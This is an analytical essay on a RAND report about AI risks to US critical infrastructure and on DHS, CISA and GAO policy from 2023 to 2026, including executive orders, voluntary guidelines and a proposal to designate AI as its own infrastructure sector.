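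The question also would not have counted preparation. Its background notes cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out about 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. Such spying can give a state access that it keeps for a later crisis.

Six months without a qualifying attack is also a small part of ten years. If, for illustration, the chance of such an attack were 4% in every half-year, the chance of at least one over the decade would be about 56%.

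### Accumulating risk

Gerstein and Leidy concluded that problems with AI would accumulate as cities and infrastructure operators used more of it and hostile users became more numerous and capable. Their example, as prog.world relays it, is the electricity grid, where AI that forecasts demand also enlarges the "digital footprint" and gives hackers more places to enter. Internet-connected devices such as smart meters and remote sensors add to the problem.

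Additions that may each be sensible can together give an intruder more ways into a system and let them do more damage. For example, a utility might install sensors to improve its forecasts, connect them to an outside computing service, and later rely on the forecasts to decide which power plants to run. Gerstein and Leidy expected such systems to become deeply embedded, and thought the stakes would be very high if one failed catastrophically.

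Two later arguments strengthen the point. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some human labor gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. A control room that has relied on software for ten years may no longer employ anyone who remembers how to balance the grid by hand. Sharma and Pursiainen add that AI handles cascading failures and other crises outside the assumptions of its training poorly. Operators would then lose the software's help when they most needed it. Sharma and Pursiainen propose limiting AI's autonomy, with four forms of human oversight matched to how complex a task is and how severe a failure would be.

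Shared suppliers create a further danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that a single attack on the technology behind AI could have cascading effects across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). In an invented example, 20 utilities each use their own forecasting system, and each system fails badly on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that five or more fail on the same day is about one in 730,000. If all 20 instead use the same model, and a fault in it causes bad failures on 1% of days, they all fail together on those days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but neighboring utilities could help each other only if the failures were independent.

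Assessing one utility at a time would miss this, so Gerstein and Leidy were right to look at infrastructure as a whole. However, the cumulative growth they describe is mainly about wider use and more attackers.

### Recommendations

Much of what Gerstein and Leidy wrote about managing AI is observation rather than advice. They noted, correctly, that private companies own a large share of infrastructure and that balancing efficiency against security would be a central challenge. They also wanted AI to be responsible, fair, traceable, reliable and governable, a list that closely follows the ethical principles the Department of Defense adopted for its own AI in 2020.

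The digest by prog.world attributes four more definite pieces of advice to them.

| Advice | Who could act | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| State an AI system's values and goals clearly | Developers, and operators when they buy a system | Low: includes no way to check that the system follows them |
| Develop constraints that keep AI within human expectations and norms | Developers, operators and regulators | Low: does not identify the actions that need limits |
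| Improve understanding of unsupervised machine learning | DHS S&T and other research funders | Moderate: identifies a subject for research |
| Include generative adversarial networks in AI platforms | Developers | High: names a technique |

Unsupervised machine learning finds patterns in data that nobody has labeled. Gerstein and Leidy were concerned that such systems are harder to monitor, since there may be no agreed right answer to compare with the output. Their advice to research this problem best suits their sponsor, because DHS S&T can pay for research without authority over a private utility.

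The most specific recommendation, that AI platforms include a generative adversarial network, is also the most doubtful. Such a network trains two models against each other, one to produce realistic fake data and the other to distinguish it from real data. Gerstein and Leidy thought the technique could help systems judge credibility and detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of people. But a detector trained against one source of fakes may miss those from another, and the same training also produces better fakes. The technique has uses in some security products, but there is little reason for every AI platform in a power station to include it.

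GAO's 2026 policy options include more practical advice. One option is to require human authorization before an AI security tool takes a consequential action. Another is to keep a predictable fallback, such as a rule-based tool or a manual procedure, for critical security functions in case the AI fails. GAO presents these as choices for policymakers, not formal recommendations, but a utility could write either into a contract now. The OT Cyber Coalition, which drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, addresses its 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

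Gerstein and Leidy's advice on constraints could become equally practical with some engineering detail. For example, a water company might let AI propose a chlorine dose while a separate controller rejects any dose outside a range set by the company's engineers. The company could test this rule before installation, and an inspector could check it afterwards.

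## DHS policy on AI in critical infrastructure, 2023 to 2026

President Biden gave DHS instructions on AI in Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. He signed it on October 30, 2023, about six months before Gerstein and Leidy's RAND report for the department appeared. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot by itself impose new duties on a private water company. It can, however, direct agencies to use regulatory powers that Congress has already given them.

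### Executive Order 14110

The White House order set a series of deadlines for infrastructure. Within 90 days, and at least yearly after that, sector risk management agencies and other agencies that regulate infrastructure had to send DHS an assessment of the risks of AI in their sectors. The agencies had to cover how AI might expose systems to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and consider how to reduce that exposure. The order encouraged independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to contribute but did not require them to.

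DHS had 180 days to write safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. It had to draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also had to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the secretary and the infrastructure sectors.

The order also gave the national security adviser and the White House budget director 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate agencies' work on making suitable parts of them mandatory. DHS released the guidelines on April 29, 2024, so the deadline fell at about Christmas, less than four weeks before Biden left office. Federal agencies often take more than a year to write a regulation, so they had little chance of finishing one before he left.

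### The roadmap and the guidelines

The DHS AI roadmap of March 2024 mainly concerned the department's own use of AI and required nothing of infrastructure companies. It announced pilot projects in criminal investigations, emergency management and immigration services, according to a DHS press release (2024).

The April guidelines did address those companies, but they offered measures that owners and operators "can consider". CISA led the work and drew on its own analysis of the first sector assessments, which agencies had submitted in January. Those assessments identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit published that December. The broad adoption that Gerstein and Leidy forecast began modestly. Agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and they expected more complex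 uses to come later.

The guidelines follow the four functions of NIST's framework, which Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) lists as govern, map, measure and manage. A railway that wants AI to inspect its tracks, for example, would first decide who is responsible for the system (govern). It would then work out where the system will be used and what could go wrong (map), test how often the system misses a cracked rail (measure), and fix or limit the uses with the worst risks (manage).

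DHS sorted the risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. NISO's summary of the RAND report instead describes two kinds of use case. The examples in this table are invented.

| DHS category | Example | Corresponding RAND use case |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | A criminal uses AI to write messages that trick a utility's staff into revealing passwords | Adversaries use AI against infrastructure |
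| Attacks targeting AI systems | An intruder feeds false readings to a utility's forecasting model | Operators use AI to monitor and control infrastructure |
| Failures in AI design and implementation | A model trained on mild winters badly underestimates demand during a freeze | Operators use AI to monitor and control infrastructure |

RAND groups risks by who is using the AI, while DHS groups them by how the harm occurs. The DHS version is more useful to an operator because it separates problems that need different remedies. Better network security might stop an intruder, but it would not fix a model trained without data from a hard freeze. The DHS categories also make accidents harder to overlook. An analyst who builds every scenario from a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence may look for an attacker and miss hazards such as weather.

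Neither scheme has an obvious category for the risk that many operators will depend on one supplier. An assessor could classify each utility's bad forecast as a design failure and still miss that the bad forecasts would all happen on the same day.

### What operators said

In June 2024, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop for government officials, researchers and people from the communications, information technology, water, energy and financial services sectors. Microsoft paid for the workshop. Gerstein and 14 others wrote the report, which CSET published in October.

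Participants described AI as both familiar and new. Operators had used older forms of machine learning for years, for instance to spot suspicious network activity. Generative AI, which produces text or code, was newer. CSET found no explicit example of its use in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, in the federal reports and research literature it reviewed beforehand. Many of those reports did not specify what kind of AI an operator was using, or whether a system was in service or still in a laboratory, so they were a weak basis for judging risk.

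Operators had practical reasons for caution. Some systems can go offline only briefly, which makes it hard to install or test anything. Older machinery may not produce digital records that a model could learn from. Thorough testing can be too expensive or impossible when the software would control physical equipment. Small providers also struggle to pay for staff who understand AI, though the workshop report argues that they need AI for cyber defense.

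Participants complained that there was too much government guidance and that it was too general. NIST alone had separate frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and privacy. The cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each include a function for protective measures, but the AI framework does not. Companies were unsure how to combine the three frameworks, and those with little money couldn't tell from the guidance which practices to adopt first. Responsibility for AI risk within companies was often unclear, and one participant called it a "hot potato".

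The workshop also identified a difficulty for any future regulation. Infrastructure companies are used to rules that they either meet or fail, but an AI model gives the right answer only some of the time. A regulator could not sensibly require a forecasting model never to be wrong, but it could set a maximum error rate or require the operator to keep the system safe when the model fails. Compliance with the second rule would be easier to check, and the rule would still apply after the operator replaced the model.

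This was a small, invited group, and most of the industry authors whose employers the report lists worked for large companies or a trade association. The report notes that small providers have little voice in setting standards. Its account of their problems is plausible, but much of it probably came from people who do not run a small water system.

### The Roles and Responsibilities Framework

In November 2024, DHS published the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure, which it developed with its new advisory board. The April guidelines had addressed owners and operators, many of whom buy AI that they cannot inspect, and the framework also covered their suppliers. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the framework as a resource for every layer of the AI supply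 chain.

The framework divides the work among five groups:

- Cloud and computing providers should vet their own suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centers and watch for suspicious activity.
- AI developers should design models securely, test them for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, and support independent assessment of models that pose greater risks.
- Infrastructure owners and operators should protect customers' data, be open about their use of AI, monitor how systems perform and keep people involved in consequential decisions.
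- Civil society groups, including universities and consumer advocates, should contribute to standards and research.
- Public bodies should use AI responsibly in their own services and support good practice through standards, research and regulation.

All of these responsibilities are voluntary, Federal News Network reported in *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The framework kept the guidelines' three risk categories.

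Dividing the work this way makes sense because an infrastructure operator cannot check how a developer trained its model, and the developer does not know what equipment the operator will connect it to. But if the developer skips a test, the operator can only rely on its contract or threaten to switch developers. A national bank may have enough bargaining power to insist on the test, but a town water department probably does not.

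### GAO's review of the sector assessments

Nine agencies had submitted 17 assessments by January 2024, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure. GAO checked the assessments against six activities that it took from federal guidance and discussed with outside experts and DHS.

| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Two left out elements such as their sources |
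| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Only one included the likelihood of harm |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One identified none |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 of 17 | Ten did not attempt it |

The agencies could describe how AI was used and list sensible precautions, but they could not show which precautions mattered most. One assessment mentioned strategies for keeping a network reliable but did not identify any. GAO withheld the sectors' names because the information might be sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the water sector did worse than the banking sector.

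Agencies attributed the shortcomings to the 90-day deadline and a lack of data about a fast-changing technology. GAO also blamed DHS for not asking for likelihood, a level of risk or a match between risks and remedies in its original template. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. CISA officials acknowledged that the November framework did not cover it either.

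GAO was right that an agency needs some idea of likelihood to set priorities. But CISA had little historical data to estimate it from, and the National Research Council had criticized DHS years earlier for numbers more precise than its evidence justified. A rough ranking with written reasons would meet both concerns better than a percentage CISA could not support.

GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to address the gaps, and share them with every sector risk management agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. According to GAO's page on the review, the recommendation is still open, and as of February 2026 DHS had moved the date to March 31, 2027.

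### Revocation and a new approach in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, when the second round of sector assessments was due at the end of the month. This ended the requirement for yearly AI assessments and the instruction to work toward mandatory guidelines. The agencies still have a general duty to assess risks to their sectors under the 2021 defense authorization act, and they can include AI in that work.

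The revocation did not automatically withdraw the DHS guidelines or framework. A second order, three days later, required officials to review actions taken under the revoked order and to change or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. That month, DHS also ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI board that had helped write the framework.

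Another order in March 2025 shifted more responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments and began a review of federal infrastructure policy. The law-firm article *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* warned that the review could greatly change the roles of federal agencies. The order also required DHS to propose changes to the national critical functions, the categories HSOAC had used in its climate study for CISA.

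DHS attributes its delay on GAO's recommendation to this review. The review paused work on National Security Memorandum 22, the April 2024 document that reaffirmed the 16 sectors and the agencies responsible for them. DHS told GAO it did not expect final guidance before June 2026 and would need more time to carry it out. This explains why DHS might hesitate to redesign the whole assessment process, but it is a weaker reason for leaving likelihood out of a template, since an agency will need to consider likelihood whatever the outcome of the review.

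The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on DHS to lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which infrastructure sectors could exchange information about threats to AI security. It also directed DHS to issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and called for CISA's incident-response playbooks to cover AI systems. Companies' participation remained voluntary. CSET's workshop report had recommended using existing information-sharing centers for AI security and considering a central body to analyze both safety and security. The Action Plan's center is closer to the security half of that idea, so operators would still need somewhere to report AI failures that weren't caused by attacks.

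CISA addressed such failures in December 2025, when it joined Australian and other foreign agencies in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology. The guidance tells operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether each use justifies them, establish clear governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. It advises against relying on large language models for safety decisions. The guidance is more specific than the April 2024 guidelines and closer to what the workshop participants wanted, but it is also voluntary.

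### The position in late 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It responds mainly to the concern that advanced AI can find and exploit software flaws. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. It also required CISA to help infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. The order singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kind of small providers that were a concern at the Georgetown workshop.

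The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA were to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives July 2 as the deadline for the directives. A day after the signing, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said a directive would come out that week and deal partly with managing vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*.

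The binding parts of the order apply to federal agencies. Operators choose whether to join the clearinghouse, and AI developers choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

This order does more than the 2023 order to defend against attacks, but less to address AI that fails on its own. It does not instruct anyone to assess what happens when an operator's own model makes a bad decision. A utility might therefore get federal help finding flaws in its software but have to rely on voluntary advice about whether AI should control its pumps. Help with software flaws is valuable, especially for a small utility, but the order leaves AI failures, one of the three DHS risk categories, largely to CISA's earlier guidance.

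State law adds to the uncertainty. Workshop participants had complained about differing state rules on data and security. A December 2025 executive order sought to override state AI laws with federal policy. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes the June order as building on the December one. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, so companies still have to follow state rules unless Congress or a court overrides them.

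### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The policies so far treat AI as a tool used in critical infrastructure. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the president designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector, covering model developers, data centers, specialized chips and the services that deliver AI to customers.

When CISA evaluates a potential new sector, it considers the sector's coherence, the harm from disruption, whether existing rules manage the sector's risks adequately, and whether the sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation. ARI argues that AI meets these criteria because many services depend on a few models, and attackers can corrupt training data or steal model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Designation would give the AI sector its own risk management agency, formal channels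 between companies and government, and incident-reporting duties under a 2022 law.

In 2024 the government turned down similar proposals to create sectors for space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology). Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense. The same objection applies to AI, which hospitals, banks and power companies all use, and the existing information technology sector already covers much of the computing industry. ARI replies that no current authority manages AI's particular risks at the necessary scale. This is its best argument, because an agency responsible for hospitals is poorly placed to investigate a flaw in a model that banks also use.

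A new sector would have limited effect without new legal powers. ARI itself asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, which suggests that coordination alone is not enough. The new agency would also join a system whose rules are under review. A simpler first step would be to make an existing agency clearly responsible for failures in AI models used in several sectors.

### Evidence of the RAND report's influence

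No DHS document is known to cite Gerstein and Leidy's report. The only documented citation in this policy area is in the Georgetown workshop report, where CSET lists it among nine background sources from research organizations and industry. Gerstein co-wrote the workshop report, so the citation is weak evidence that the work had reached a wider audience.

CISA included the DHS risk categories in guidance to the sector agencies in late 2023, months before RAND published its report. GAO traces the April 2024 guidelines to CISA's analysis of the sector assessments and to existing government policy, and does not mention RAND in that account. HSOAC works closely with DHS and may have shared its findings privately, but there is no public record of officials using them.
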